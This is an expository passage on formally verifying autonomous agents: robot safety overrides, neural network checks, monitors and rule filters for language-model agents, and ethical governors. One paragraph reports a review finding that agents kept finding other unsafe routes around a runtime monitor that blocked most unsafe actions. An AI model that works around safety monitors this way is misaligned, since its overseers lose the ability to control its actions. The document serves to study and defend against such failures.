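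A slow driver would be a particular problem, because the leader orders the gap to close if it isn't told in time that the vehicle has joined. The driver might still be moving into the gap at that point, and none of the properties printed in the paper rules this out. The proof also omits some of the situations in which timing matters most. The team had to leave out the procedures for coping with delayed messages because AJPF could not verify any property once they were added.

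*Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) added reasoning about space. Each vehicle has a reservation, the space it needs to operate safely. To change lanes, it claims space in another lane, and if it decides the change is safe, the claim becomes a reservation.

### Where the radiation robot's numbers come from

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) uses separate models for logic and probability. The robot patrols four waypoints in a nuclear store. A "safety wrapper" between its navigator and its motors slows the robot if radiation passes one threshold, and halts it to await retrieval if radiation passes a higher one.

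The team first described the controllers in RoboChart, a notation for robot software that can include timing. They used the model checker FDR4 to show that the wrapper never gets stuck and is deterministic. Another requirement matches each radiation reading to the right speed command. The printed version of this requirement is untimed, so it specifies the order of events but not the delay between them.

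For the PRISM model, the team set the probability of entering a forbidden zone to 0.01 per move. At each new waypoint, radiation is at the warning level with probability 0.08 and critical with probability 0.02. The team gave no source for these values and did not test others. This is understandable in an illustrative example, but a real assurance case would depend on these numbers.

A rough calculation by hand shows how much. Let e be the probability of entering a forbidden zone on a move and c the probability of critical radiation at a waypoint, and suppose the robot halts as soon as it meets critical radiation. A successful mission takes four moves. A critical reading after the last move comes too late to prevent success, so the probability of success is (1 − e)⁴(1 − c)³:

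| e | c | Probability of success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.90 |
| 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.59 |

To be 95 per cent confident that e is no more than 0.01, the team would need to see 299 moves in a row without an entry into a forbidden zone. This number is correct only if the moves are independent, and they might not be. For example, a robot with a mistake in its map could enter the same zone on every patrol.

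The formulas need as much care as the probabilities. The paper describes one property as a guarantee that critical radiation always triggers retrieval, but prints it in a form equivalent to

P≥1[◇(critical ∧ retrieval)]

This formula requires every mission to meet critical radiation at some point, so it fails if even a few missions never do. A closer translation would be P≥1[□(critical ⇒ ◇retrieval)]. The printed model would fail this version too, because its navigator and wrapper take their steps separately, so the robot can sometimes move on and get a safe reading before the wrapper reacts.

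Another property is the probability that the robot stays safe and keeps its battery at 30 per cent or more. Each move at full speed uses 20 per cent of the battery, so an uneventful mission of four moves ends at 20 per cent and counts as a failure.

Abeywickrama and colleagues use "continuous assurance" to mean keeping the assurance case up to date as the robot and its surroundings change. They wrote a plugin that reruns PRISM and regenerates part of the assurance case whenever an engineer saves the file of properties. The probabilities are in a different file, so changing one would not trigger an update. The team also plans monitors that reopen a claim if experience contradicts an assumption, but has implemented only the design-time part so far. Such a monitor could count critical readings. The model predicts about ten in 500 readings, so 30 would be a strong reason to change the probability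 and run PRISM again.

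## What can be assured when perception, control or planning is learned?

A PRISM model can include a camera that misses one person in fifty without describing how the camera's software decides what it sees. This software is usually a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training. A neural network has no explicit beliefs, goals or plans for AJPF to look up. A large language model, a neural network trained to continue text, may write a convincing reason for each choice, but that reason is also output from the network and may not describe how the network made the choice.

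Engineers can try to verify the learned component itself, keep it under a verified agent that makes the important decisions, or let it control the machine with a verified agent that can override it.

### Verifying a neural network

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed calculation, so a tool can prove facts about it. Take a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and an output y:

- h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
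- h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)
- y = h₁ + h₂

Suppose both inputs lie between 0.4 and 0.6, and engineers want to prove that y never exceeds 0.3. A quick method works out a range for each quantity in turn. Both differences lie between −0.2 and 0.2, so h₁ and h₂ each lie between 0 and 0.2, and y lies between 0 and 0.4. That range is too wide to prove the requirement. The requirement does hold, because h₁ and h₂ are never both above zero, so y never exceeds 0.2. To prove this, a tool has to treat x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ < x₂ as separate cases. A network with 100 units like h₁ could need up to 2¹⁰⁰ cases, so exact proofs, like model checking, can require more time or memory than a computer has.

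Specifying what the network should do is often harder. Engineers might prove that changing every pixel of a picture by up to 1 per cent never changes the network's answer, but that answer could be wrong for all of those pictures. To prove that the network recognises people, they would need a formula for which pictures contain a person, and such a formula would make the network largely unnecessary. Learned controllers are easier to specify because their inputs and outputs are physical quantities. For example, a tool can test a small network against the requirement "If the gap is under two metres, do not accelerate".

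### A safety agent that can stop the robot

If engineers can't verify a network, they can limit what it decides. In the layered design, a network may supply percepts such as "human", and the agent decides how to respond. The proof about the agent's choices holds regardless of how often the network is right, but any conclusion about real people depends on the network's accuracy.

An override lets the unverified software make the routine decisions as well. The idea comes from safety instrumented functions, which nuclear plants, chemical works and the oil and gas industry use to take a set action when a dangerous condition arises, such as opening a relief valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis applied it to robots in *Safe-ROS*. One subsystem does the normal work and may contain neural networks or other unverified components. A separate safety system watches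 for hazards and can take control.

The team tried the design on an AgileX Scout Mini, a four-wheeled robot with a laser scanner, which had to visit three inspection points and return to its starting position. They chose a single safety requirement, that the robot must stop immediately when it detects an obstacle within 5 cm.

The safety function is a Gwendolen agent with one plan:

```
+too_close : {True} ← stop_moving, +stopped
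```

It works as follows:

1. The scanner publishes its distance readings. A Java program takes the smallest and, if it is below 0.05 metres, gives the agent the percept "too_close".
2. The new belief triggers the plan. The agent sends a stop signal and adds the belief "stopped".
3. A program between the navigation software and the wheels, which the team calls the orchestrator node, receives the signal. It normally forwards every velocity command unchanged, but after a stop signal it replaces them with zero.

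The navigation software in this prototype came from standard ROS packages, which estimate the robot's position statistically and search for a path. It was not a neural network, so the experiment does not show how often a learned controller would need to be stopped or what it would do after an interruption.

### The proofs and the tests

To check the agent, the team wrote the requirement in the restricted English of FRET and then in AJPF's property language:

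□(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped)

AJPF found no violation. "Immediately" has become "eventually", because AJPF cannot express a time limit.

The orchestrator node is a Python program, so the team wrote a model of its logic in Dafny and proved three obligations automatically:

| Event | What Dafny proved about the model |
|---|---|
| The node starts | No stop request is active |
| A message arrives from the agent | The stop request takes the value of the message, true or false |
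| A velocity command arrives | The output is zero if a stop request is active, and equals the command otherwise |

The last obligation holds for every possible velocity command, whether it comes from a path planner, a neural network or a faulty program. The main attraction of an override is that engineers can prove something about a controller's output without knowing how the controller works.

The team then tested the whole system in a simulated nuclear waste store. The agent stopped the robot so often that they had to adjust the path planner to keep the robot away from unsafe areas, and the agent still intervened several times. In a laboratory, they placed cones and barrels in the robot's way, moved some from their mapped positions, and moved others while the robot was driving. The robot stopped every time it detected an obstacle within the limit.

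The paper does not give the number of tests, the robot's speed or its final distance from each obstacle. The simulated and physical tests also took place in different surroundings, so their results are hard to compare. The University of Manchester's *Simulating the A&V Robot Lab for use in Corroborative Verification* (2026), a project proposal, suggests building a simulation of the laboratory so that a real and a simulated robot can perform the same task.

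### Did AJPF ever see an obstacle?

If the agent never believes "too_close" during the check, the AJPF property holds vacuously, meaning it holds regardless of how the agent would have responded to an obstacle. The rescue robot's misprinted requirement would have held in the same way.

The paper prints the method that supplies percepts during the check. The method makes one random choice, which decides whether the agent receives the percept "stopped". It never supplies "too_close", and the agent's only plan doesn't add that belief either. If the team ran the method as printed, and nothing else in the environment supplied "too_close", the proof was vacuous.

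Since the project's code is public, anybody with a working copy of AJPF can check whether the agent ever believed it was too close to an obstacle by trying to prove □¬B too_close. If the proof succeeds, the agent never held that belief, and the original result provides no evidence about stopping. If it fails, the counterexample shows a run in which the agent had to respond.

Fixing the environment would not be enough, because the agent adds the belief "stopped" itself. The table shows what AJPF should report for four versions of the plan. The environment supplies both percepts at random in the third column and only "stopped" in the last.

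| Body of the plan | Does the agent send a stop signal? | Result with "too_close" supplied | Result with the printed method |
|---|---|---|---|
| stop_moving, +stopped | Yes | Holds | Holds |
| +stopped | No | Holds | Holds |
| stop_moving | Yes | Fails | Holds |
| No plan at all | No | Fails | Holds |

The second version never stops the robot but passes both checks. The third stops the robot but fails a check, because the environment might never supply "stopped". The property therefore tests whether the agent records that it has stopped, regardless of the signal.

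A better requirement would use the operator for the agent's last action:

□(B too_close ⇒ ◇A stop_moving)

The new formula would reveal the flaw in the second version. But stop_moving is the agent's only action, so it remains the last action once the agent has taken it, and the formula would test only the response to the first obstacle. The original formula has the same weakness, because the program never removes the belief "stopped". To cover later obstacles, the program would have to record when the robot starts moving again.

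### Five centimetres in practice

The missing deadline matters because 5 cm is a short distance. A robot travelling at speed v, with a delay t between the laser reading and the brakes and a deceleration a, needs a distance of

vt + v²/2a

to stop. Suppose the delay is a tenth of a second and the deceleration is 1 m/s². At 0.2 metres per second the robot stops in 4 cm, just inside the limit. At 0.5 metres per second it needs 17.5 cm and hits the obstacle. The agent would satisfy □(B too_close ⇒ ◇B stopped) in both cases.

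A laser scanner measures distance from its own position, but the requirement concerns distance from the robot. The two distances are equal only if the scanner is at the robot's edge or the software corrects for the scanner's position. The paper does not print the function that extracts the smallest reading, so readers can't tell whether it makes this correction.

The Dafny model also differs from the node it represents. In the model, the node outputs zero only when another velocity command arrives. The team describes the property as covering "current and new" commands, but if the navigation software sent "drive forward" and then crashed, the model would produce no output to cancel that command. Whether the robot stopped would depend on its motor controller. A ROS velocity command also contains six numbers, three for linear movement and three for turning, but the model has only three.

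According to the paper's text, the node resumes forwarding after a stop when no new stop signals arrive, but in the Dafny model the robot stays still until the node receives the value "false". The printed plan runs when the agent gains the belief "too_close", so a robot waiting 3 cm from a wall might produce only one stop signal. If the Python program follows the text, the robot could start moving again while it is still too close.

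In both accounts, the node forwards commands if it has never received a stop signal. If the agent crashes before the robot reaches an obstacle, the node receives no stop signal, just as when the path is clear. A node that stopped the robot unless it kept receiving an "all clear" message would remove this fault but would cause some unnecessary stops.

### Sharing a sensor, and stopping in the wrong place

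An override protects the robot only from failures that do not also disable the safety system. In the prototype, the safety system and the navigation software run on the same robot and computer and use the same laser scanner. If the scanner missed a glass panel, both the planner and the safety agent would receive the wrong data. Benjumea and her team shared the hardware for convenience, and they intend to use separate processors and duplicate sensors in a final version. The agent already runs in Java outside ROS, while the navigation software uses C++ and Python, so a single programming error is less likely to affect both.

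A safety agent can easily measure distances independently of the controller, because a second laser scanner can do this without a neural network. Independence is much harder to achieve when only a learned component can recognise the hazard. A safety agent that has to stop for people but not for barrels needs some way to tell them apart, and if it relies on the same network as the controller, neither will detect a person the network misses.

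The team also warn that a stopped robot is not necessarily safe. It may have stopped next to a strong radiation source, and while the stop request is active, the node also replaces any command to reverse with zero. They accept that a simple hardware cut-off could do everything their present agent does. An agent would be more useful for a task that requires choosing among several actions, such as returning to the door. They suggest storing a safe route inside the safety system so that this choice would not depend on the navigation software. The verification would then have to cover driving, which is harder to get right than stopping.

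### When the robot changes after the proof

A learned component can change during a mission, and so can the machine's hardware. *Adaptable and Verifiable BDI Reasoning* proposes an agent that keeps a self-model, which is a record of its own abilities. For each action, it lists the conditions needed to start the action (preconditions) and the expected effects (postconditions). An action begins as "Functional", becomes "Suspect" if it is failing, and becomes "Deprecated" after repeated failures.

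In the example, a Mars rover has to collect a rock at waypoint B and analyse it at waypoint C. If the drive from A to B exceeds its limit on time or energy, the agent records a failure. It tries again if the failure seems to be a one-off. If the problem persists, a planner searches for a replacement, such as another route. If no existing action works, the rover learns a description of a new one from experience. The planner then patches the rover's plans, and AJPF checks the patched version.

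The proposal is a research programme, not a tested system, and its monitoring procedure needs work. Taken literally, the procedure marks an action as failed if its expected effects are absent at any moment while it is running. A working rover's drive to B would therefore fail at the first check, because the rover is not at B until the drive ends. The procedure also assumes that every report the agent receives is correct.

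A worn wheel and a patched plan affect an earlier proof in different ways:

| Change | What happens to the proof about the agent | What happens to conclusions about the world |
|---|---|---|
| An action becomes less reliable, and the plans stay the same | It still holds if the verification environment included the action's failures | They fail if they assumed that the action works |
| The agent's plans change | It no longer applies, because it concerns a different program | They need a new proof about the agent |
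| An action keeps its name but gets new effects | It still holds if the environment included those effects | They hold only if the new action meets the old assumptions |

The proposal assumes that changed plans need a new check, but suggests that a replacement action which achieves the old effects "fully or partially" might not require one for the whole system. Contracts give a more precise condition. Let Pre and Post be the old action's preconditions and effects, and Pre′ and Post′ the new ones. Engineers can keep conclusions that depended only on the old description if

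Pre ⇒ Pre′ and Post′ ⇒ Post

The new action must therefore work wherever the old one did and achieve at least as much. Suppose the old route to B used at most 20 per cent of the battery and the new one may use 35 per cent. Both bring the rover to B, but the new route does not meet the second requirement because it may use more battery, so an argument that the rover has enough charge left to reach C is no longer valid. An action that achieved less would be enough only if nothing else relied on what was missing.

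Checking again also takes time. One check on the unmanned aircraft's agent took nearly two hours, so a machine that patched its plans during a mission might have to wait somewhere safe for the result. Under the proposal, a controlled stop is preferable when a drone cannot learn safely from its failures.

### Language models inside BDI agents

Recent projects have put language models into the reasoning cycle. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) describes one, NatBDI, in which programmers write plans in a restricted form of English. To decide whether a plan applies, the agent gives its beliefs and the plan's guard to a language model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. Suppose the guard is "the corridor is blocked" and the agent believes "boxes are stacked across the corridor". A Gwendolen agent would need a belief rule to connect the two, but in NatBDI the language model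 judges whether the belief implies the guard.

This makes the plans easier to write and read, but it removes the exact guards that AJPF depends on. During checking, engineers could replace the language model with a random yes-or-no choice, so that AJPF explores both answers. A requirement that passed this test would hold however badly the language model judged the guards. But few useful requirements would pass, because the search would include runs in which the agent applied every plan at the wrong time. The rescue robot's main requirement, for instance, depends on guards to stop the robot from leaving too early.

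Language models can also write the plans, one of the uses that *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025) covers. This is less of a problem for verification if the result is an ordinary agent program, because AJPF can check a program whoever wrote it. Before the agent uses any of the plans, engineers can reject those that fail the check. They still have to write the requirements and wait for the check to finish.

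### One output or every execution?

Many language-model agents have no BDI program. The language model receives a task, chooses a tool such as a database search or a payment system, reads the result and chooses again. Researchers have started to apply formal methods to these agents too, but "verified" can mean very different things.

*Soteria* (2026) comes closest to the approach in AJPF. The language model must write its plan in a small formal language, as a set of stages with conditions for moving between them. In one example, a rule requires an airline's agent to check that none of the flights in a reservation has been flown before cancelling it. The model's plan is to look up the reservation, cancel it if the customer booked within the last 24 hours, and refuse otherwise. The verifier finds that the path to cancellation skips the check on flown flights and rejects the plan before the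 agent has used any tool. The verification covers the paths through that plan, but the next customer's request may lead to a different plan, which must be verified separately.

Other systems verify a set of rules in advance and apply them to each action. In *VeriGuard* (2025), a program generates a policy from the user's safety requirements, and formal verification proves that the policy meets them. Each of the agent's actions must then pass a check against the policy. *ActGov* (2026) has a language model draft rules from descriptions of the tools, records of harmless tasks and records of successful attacks. The Z3 solver searches for cases that the rules miss or on which they conflict, and an administrator must approve the rules before they take effect. Because the solver runs in advance, it doesn't delay the agent.

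*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) focuses on the order of actions. It translates rules into logic and restricts the language model's output as the model generates it. The paper reports that agents always followed the rules on several benchmarks and took no harmful actions.

In *VReAct*, Afoud and Wu (2026) attach simple tests to a language-model agent, such as whether an answer appears in any of the documents it retrieved. They state that these tests check only one result of one execution. In a pilot study, the versions without the tests answered none of ten questions, while the best version answered eight and declined the other two. A test will still pass any answer that is wrong in a way it does not cover.

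| Approach | What a favourable result covers |
|---|---|
| AJPF | Every execution of the agent program under the stated inputs |
| *Soteria* | Every path through one plan |
| *VeriGuard* and *ActGov* | The policy or rules; each action still has to pass them at run time |
| *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* | The order of actions, for the rules that somebody has written |
| *VReAct* | One result of one execution |

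Checking one action at a time can still give a guarantee about all executions. If every action must pass through a filter that blocks a certain kind of action, no execution will contain that kind of action. The orchestrator node gives this kind of guarantee, which is why an override can work with a controller that nobody understands. A filter can only prevent actions, so it can enforce "never cancel before checking" but cannot make a language model "eventually answer the customer".

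A filter that checks each action separately may also miss harm caused by a sequence of actions. For example, it may allow an agent to read a customer's record and to send an email, and so fail to stop the agent from emailing the record to a stranger. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 38 studies and concluded that guarantees from runtime monitoring cover only single steps or short sequences. In one study of agents that carry out transactions, a monitor blocked 94 per cent of unsafe actions, but the agents kept finding other unsafe routes, and in most settings they completed fewer than 5 per cent of tasks both safely and correctly. If an agent makes ten unsafe attempts, each with an independent 6 per cent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.94¹⁰, or about 46 per cent.

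The rules themselves may also be wrong. On one benchmark in the review, language models correctly translated only 24.8 to 34.2 per cent of descriptions into a formal planning language. A solver may not detect such errors, because wrongly translated rules can still be consistent. In the airline example, a translation might require the agent to look up whether a flight has been flown without requiring it to act on the answer. Dantas and colleagues rate the evidence for seven of their nine main findings as very uncertain because each depends on one or two studies. These percentages may therefore not apply to other agents.

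### How much should the verified agent decide?

In his interview with Muehlhauser, Fisher argued for keeping the rational agent as small as possible. He expected its rules to stay fairly easy to understand as their number grew, but the tools for analysing them scale less well, and verifying a very large agent is likely to be infeasible. Planners should therefore remain in separate modules below the agent, which requests options from them and chooses between those options. Fisher hoped that a logical language would let programmers express in 100 or 1,000 rules what might otherwise take 100,000.

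The objection is that the decisions that matter may then be made elsewhere. An agent that chooses perfectly among three routes can't help if all three are dangerous. The one-plan agent in *Safe-ROS* is about as small as an agent can be, and it makes only one of the decisions on which the robot's safety depends:

| Decision | What makes it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Which point to inspect next | A list of navigation goals | Tests |
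| Which path to take | The path planner | Tests, after manual adjustment |
| Whether an obstacle is too close | A threshold in the Java program | Tests |
| Whether to request a stop | The Gwendolen agent | AJPF, unless the check was vacuous, and tests |
| Whether the wheels receive zero velocity | The orchestrator node | Dafny proofs about a model, and tests |
| How to leave a dangerous place | Nothing yet | None |

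The path planner's choices caused most of the problems in simulation, and the team dealt with them by changing the planner's settings. No proof covered those changes. But moving the planner into the agent would make the agent much harder to check, and Gwendolen is badly suited to path-planning calculations.

Engineers may be able to avoid this choice by having the agent test each option before accepting it. Checking a route is usually much easier than finding one. For a route that crosses 200 grid cells, a short program can look up each cell and reject the route if any contains a known obstacle. The check would work the same way if the planner were a neural network. AJPF could then prove that the agent never follows a route that failed the check, and Dafny could prove that the check is correct for every map. Both proofs would still take the map as given, but a robot in a store where people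 move the drums has to update its map from sensor readings.

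## Can verification cover ethical choices, road rules and explanations?

An agent that tests each route before accepting it needs at least one route that passes. But sometimes every option does some harm, and the agent has to pick the least harmful one. Model checking can show that the agent follows a given ranking of harms, but not that the ranking is right.

Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, therefore separate two kinds of property. The first kind concerns the implementation, for example that the agent never chooses an option when the ranking prefers another, and they compare checking it to verification. The second concerns the ranking itself, which they test on scenarios where people already know what answer they want, such as a house on fire. They compare this to validation. It may not be possible for real dilemmas, because people don't agree on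 the answer.

### A robot that gets in the way

Ronald Arkin introduced the ethical governor, a separate component that checks a machine's proposed actions and blocks any that break a preset constraint. Blocking is little help when every option breaks a constraint, so Alan Winfield and colleagues built a governor they called a consequence engine, which compares options instead.

They tried it on e-pucks, small wheeled robots. One e-puck drove towards a target near a hole, while others played humans heading for the hole. The robot normally avoided collisions, but it could move into a human's path to make them turn aside. The engine simulated each available action and gave it a single score, a weighted sum that took account of the distances to the target and the humans, and any danger to the humans or the robot. With one human, the robot succeeded every time. With two, it rescued at least one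 in about 58 per cent of runs and both in 9 per cent.

The 2015 study *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* rebuilt the engine so that AJPF could check it. The new version is closer to a simpler scheme that Winfield and colleagues had suggested, which scores the result separately for humans and robot: for example, 0 for safe, 4 for a collision and 10 for falling into the hole. It keeps the actions with the lowest total score for humans, and then, among those, the ones with the lowest score for the robot. Suppose it has three options:

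| Action | Human | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on to the target | Falls in (10) | Safe (0) |
| Block the person's path | Collision (4) | Collision (4) |
| Push the person clear and fall in | Collision (4) | Falls in (10) |

The first step removes "carry on" and the second removes "push", so the robot blocks the person's path. It breaks its ordinary rule against collisions to prevent something worse.

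The team checked the engine by itself in a verification environment that offered four actions. Each action could have any combination of four outcomes (a human falls in the hole, the robot falls in the hole, a human collides, or the robot collides), which gives 16⁴, or 65,536, cases. AJPF proved that the engine selects an action that puts a human in the hole only if all the other actions would do so too. It also proved that the engine selects an action that puts the robot in the hole only if every alternative would either do the same or harm a human.

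The team also checked a whole scenario on a five-by-five grid with the hole in the centre. At each step the robot could move to any square, and each of two humans had a 50 per cent chance of moving towards the hole. Using AJPF, the team proved that the robot always reaches its target. They could not prove that nobody falls in, because the hole was sometimes between the robot and a person. Instead, they proved a weaker property for each human: if the robot believes that the person is in danger and that it has a safe path to them, it never believes that they have fallen in.

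The printed formula puts □ around the condition only, so it applies only if the person is in danger at every moment. Nobody is in danger at the start, so any robot would satisfy the formula. The brackets are probably misplaced, because the accompanying description begins "it is always the case that if", which puts □ around the whole implication.

In the PRISM analysis, however, the second human falls into the hole with probability 0.71875, although the first never does. Before anyone is in danger, the robot moves to the far corner because that is the safe square closest to its target. By the time the second human is in danger, the hole is in the way. The robot follows its ethical rule at every step but can still fail to save the second human, because the engine looks only one action ahead. The exact probability means little outside this crude grid, but a proof that each choice follows the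 rule can miss this kind of failure in any system.

The ranking is crude too. It places every human outcome before every robot outcome, so the robot could not move slightly too close to someone even to avoid its own destruction. It also treats an outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

### Ranking plans for an emergency landing

In *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016) built a ranking into a BDI agent's choice of plans. They wrote Eφ for the principle that it is unethical to cause or allow ¬φ. An ethical policy is a finite set of such principles, ordered by how serious each violation is, with ties allowed.

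The agent uses the ethical policy only in exceptional circumstances. According to *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (2018), the design assumes that engineers have already tested or verified the agent's normal behaviour. When no normal plan is suitable, a planner supplies candidate plans, each labelled with the principles it would violate.

In one example, an unmanned aircraft has to make an emergency landing. The principles, from most to least serious, are not to harm people (f₁), not to harm animals (f₂), not to damage itself (f₃) and not to damage property (f₄). Dennis and Fisher write this order as f₄ > f₃ > f₂ > f₁, where ">" means "is less unethical to violate", so the most important principle comes last. The aircraft may have up to four places to land:

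| Landing site | Principle violated |
|---|---|
| Empty field | None |
| Empty public road | f₄ |
| Field with overhead power lines | f₄ |
| Field containing people | f₁ |

There are 15 possible combinations of available sites. Eight include the empty field, and the agent chooses it. In six more, the road, the power-line field or both are available, so the agent can still avoid landing among people. It lands among people only in the last case, when no other site is available. The researchers used model checking to confirm that the agent behaves this way for every combination, including that it lands on the road only if there is no empty field.

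If the road and the power-line field are both available, the policy cannot choose between them, because both violate f₄. The label does not account for other aircraft that may be on the ground in the field, possibly with people inside.

The labels also don't account for probability. A tiny risk to one walker at the far end of a large field would violate f₁ just as a landing in a crowd would, so the aircraft would bring down a power line instead, even one that supplies a hospital. Designers could add principles for different levels of risk, but they would then have to rank a small risk to a person against certain damage to the power supply.

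The agent favours plans that violate fewer and less serious principles, but these two aims can conflict. One plan might kill a sheep, which violates a single principle but a more serious one than either of those violated by a plan that wrecks both the aircraft and a barn. Somebody has to decide whether number or seriousness takes priority, and proving that the program follows that decision doesn't show that the decision is right.

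Dennis and colleagues claim only that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". If the planner labels a crowded field as empty, the aircraft will land there without violating the verified property.

### The house that would not evacuate

The same kind of proof works for principles that nobody recommends. In a later study, researchers gave a governor Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which Dennis and Fisher describe as a test code with "obvious shortcomings". The researchers used AJPF to show that the governor picks a task that breaks the third law (protect yourself) only when every other task breaks the first (don't let humans come to harm) or the second (obey orders).

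Dennis and Fisher argue that it is not enough to ask the people affected for their values and have them approve the resulting list. They give an example from their own work, a smart home they programmed to follow the doctrine of double effect. This principle from Catholic theology sets conditions for actions with both good and bad effects. One condition is that a bad effect must not be the means to a good one.

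The model gave people's safety a value of +10 and having the lights on a value of −1, because they used electricity. A fire broke out at night, and the house could evacuate people only with the lights on, because they needed to see. The bad effect (−1) was therefore a means to the good one (+10), so the doctrine ruled out the evacuation.

The program applied the doctrine correctly. The values were reasonable too, since saving electricity is a sensible goal and the model makes it ten times less important than safety. The printed model also breaks another of the doctrine's conditions, because it lists "lights on" as an intended effect, and an intended effect must not be bad. The system's developers could not agree on a solution at first. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the electricity used as a later side effect of the lights being on, rather than as a means to the evacuation.

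Checking the one-sentence requirement that the house always evacuates its occupants in a fire would expose this mistake immediately, but somebody has to think of that requirement first.

### A taxi that chooses what to hit

*A Rational Agent Controlling an Autonomous Vehicle* (Fernandes, Custodio and colleagues, 2017) describes a Gwendolen agent for a driverless taxi on a grid. The taxi collects passengers, avoids fixed obstacles and, if a crash is unavoidable, chooses the obstacle with the lowest damage level, which can be low, moderate or high.

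The published check covers a single ride in which obstacles block the taxi on three sides. AJPF tried every combination of damage levels and explored 25,465 states. It confirmed that the agent adopts the goal of hitting a low-damage obstacle if there is one, and a moderate-damage obstacle if there is one but no low-damage obstacle.

"Damage" here means damage to the taxi, and hitting a pedestrian would damage a car less than hitting a wall. If engineers reused the agent on a street and rated obstacles in the same way, the agent could steer at a pedestrian rather than a wall and still satisfy the property. This is not an error in the study, because its obstacles are all static and it does not mention people among them.

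### From the Highway Code to a program

Traffic law settles many such questions in advance, so Alves, Dennis and Fisher (2021) started from the UK Highway Code in *A Double-Level Model Checking Approach for an Agent-Based Autonomous Vehicle*, using the first three of its 14 rules on road junctions. They verified 18 properties of a timed model in Uppaal and 12 of a Gwendolen agent in AJPF. The model has one car on a nine-by-nine grid, without speeds, trajectories or collision avoidance. The Highway Code does not specify how long a car should wait at a junction, so they had to choose the time limits themselves.

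One of their formulas shows how easily a rule can go wrong in translation. Rule 172 requires drivers to give way to traffic on the main road when they emerge from a junction with broken white lines. In simplified notation, the printed formula is

□((onRoad ∧ entering) ∧ ((brokenLines ∨ giveWaySign) ⇒ giveWay))

The second ∧ should be ⇒, because the printed formula requires the car to be entering a junction at every moment. The team simplified the rules again when writing the agent, so the program may well be correct even though the formula is wrong.

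Collenette, Dennis and Fisher (2022), in *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road*, covered far more of the code. Their program, RoTRA, contains 313 coded rules. A car sends it a context ("standard" or "emergency"), its beliefs and its intentions. RoTRA returns advice as actions labelled "must" or "should", and the car makes the decision. For example, if the car believes visibility is seriously reduced, it must turn on its headlights and should turn on its fog lights.

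### Exceptions and conflicts

A RoTRA rule applies if its context matches and the car reports all the beliefs and intentions the rule lists. Reporting an extra belief can therefore add advice but never remove any. Suppose the light is red and a police officer is waving the car through. If one rule lists only the red light and another only the officer's signal, both apply, and the car receives both "must stop" and "must go". To prevent this, the programmer would have to add "no officer present" to the first rule, and a similar condition to every other rule that an officer can override.

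Collenette and colleagues found that the Highway Code has an implicit order of priority, in which people directing traffic come first, followed by temporary signs, permanent signs and everyday rules. RoTRA doesn't include this order or check for conflicts. They suggest that a car can easily choose between a "must" and a "should", and may choose freely between two "shoulds". Two conflicting "musts" are the difficult case, but they note that there are few enough "must" rules to make a consistency check practical.

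In an agent program, the order of the plans can represent an exception. Alves and Schwammberger (2022), in *Towards a Digital Highway Code using Formal Modelling and Verification*, give the example of a rule against passing a red light and a green arrow that allows cars to turn on red if there is enough space. A Gwendolen program could handle both like this:

```
T1  +at_line : {B arrow, B turning, B safe_gap} ← enter
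T2  +at_line : {B red} ← wait
T3  +at_line : {B safe_gap} ← enter
```

By default, the agent selects the first plan that applies, so T1 overrides T2. Suppose the agent already has its beliefs about the lights and the gap when it reaches the line, and these don't change afterwards. Two requirements then describe the exception:

1. □(A enter ⇒ (¬B red ∨ (B arrow ∧ B turning ∧ B safe_gap)))
2. □((B at_line ∧ B red ∧ B arrow ∧ B turning ∧ B safe_gap) ⇒ ◇A enter)

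The first forbids the car to enter on red unless the exception applies. The second checks that the car does use the exception. Each catches a different mistake:

| Program | Requirement 1 | Requirement 2 |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | Holds | Holds |
| T1 without "safe_gap" | Fails | Holds |
| T2 moved above T1 | Holds | Fails |

The second requirement is stricter than the law, because the arrow permits a turn without requiring one. Temporal logic has no operator for "may", but deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, does. *Formal Raising* (2026) cites recent work by Ghosh and Smith that combines deontic logic with formal verification for an unmanned aircraft.

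Writing the exception by hand works only if the programmer has noticed the conflict. Alves and Schwammberger proposed finding conflicts automatically by turning each rule into a timed automaton and running the automata together in Uppaal, but they had not yet done this. They also expected that no single order of priority would suit every situation.

A system can also judge exceptions after the event. In *Mind the Gaps*, Sartor, Wyner and Contissa (2025) simulated a junction where a monitor, standing in for a traffic camera, records any vehicle that passes a red light as a "potential violation". A second component then checks the rules for that type of vehicle. The violation is punishable for an ordinary car, but for an ambulance it is "mitigated" and carries no penalty. They tested this in simulation without model checking, so they have not shown that it classifies every case correctly.

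Human drivers also rely on unwritten exceptions. Sartor and colleagues mention a driver who speeds because of a medical emergency and may escape a fine by explaining this. An autonomous car has no driver to make that decision, so its designers have to decide beforehand whether it may speed in such an emergency.

### "Why did you do that?"

A driver who breaks a rule can be asked for a reason. A BDI agent can supply one from a log of its beliefs, goals and plan choices, by working backwards:

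1. Find the action or belief in question, and the plan that produced it.
2. List the event that triggered the plan and the beliefs that satisfied its guard.
3. Find where each of those came from.
4. Stop at percepts, initial beliefs and initial goals.

The rescue robot from earlier, for example, searched square 1, found a person in square 2 and left. The belief "found" triggered plan P6, which added the belief "leave". Plan P4 had added "found" because the agent believed "human" and at(2), and "human" came from a percept. The robot could therefore explain that it left because its sensors reported a person in square 2 and it had sent the lifter there.

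An engineer who follows the log can also see that the belief at(2) came from plan P2 and not from a sensor, which the short answer would leave out.

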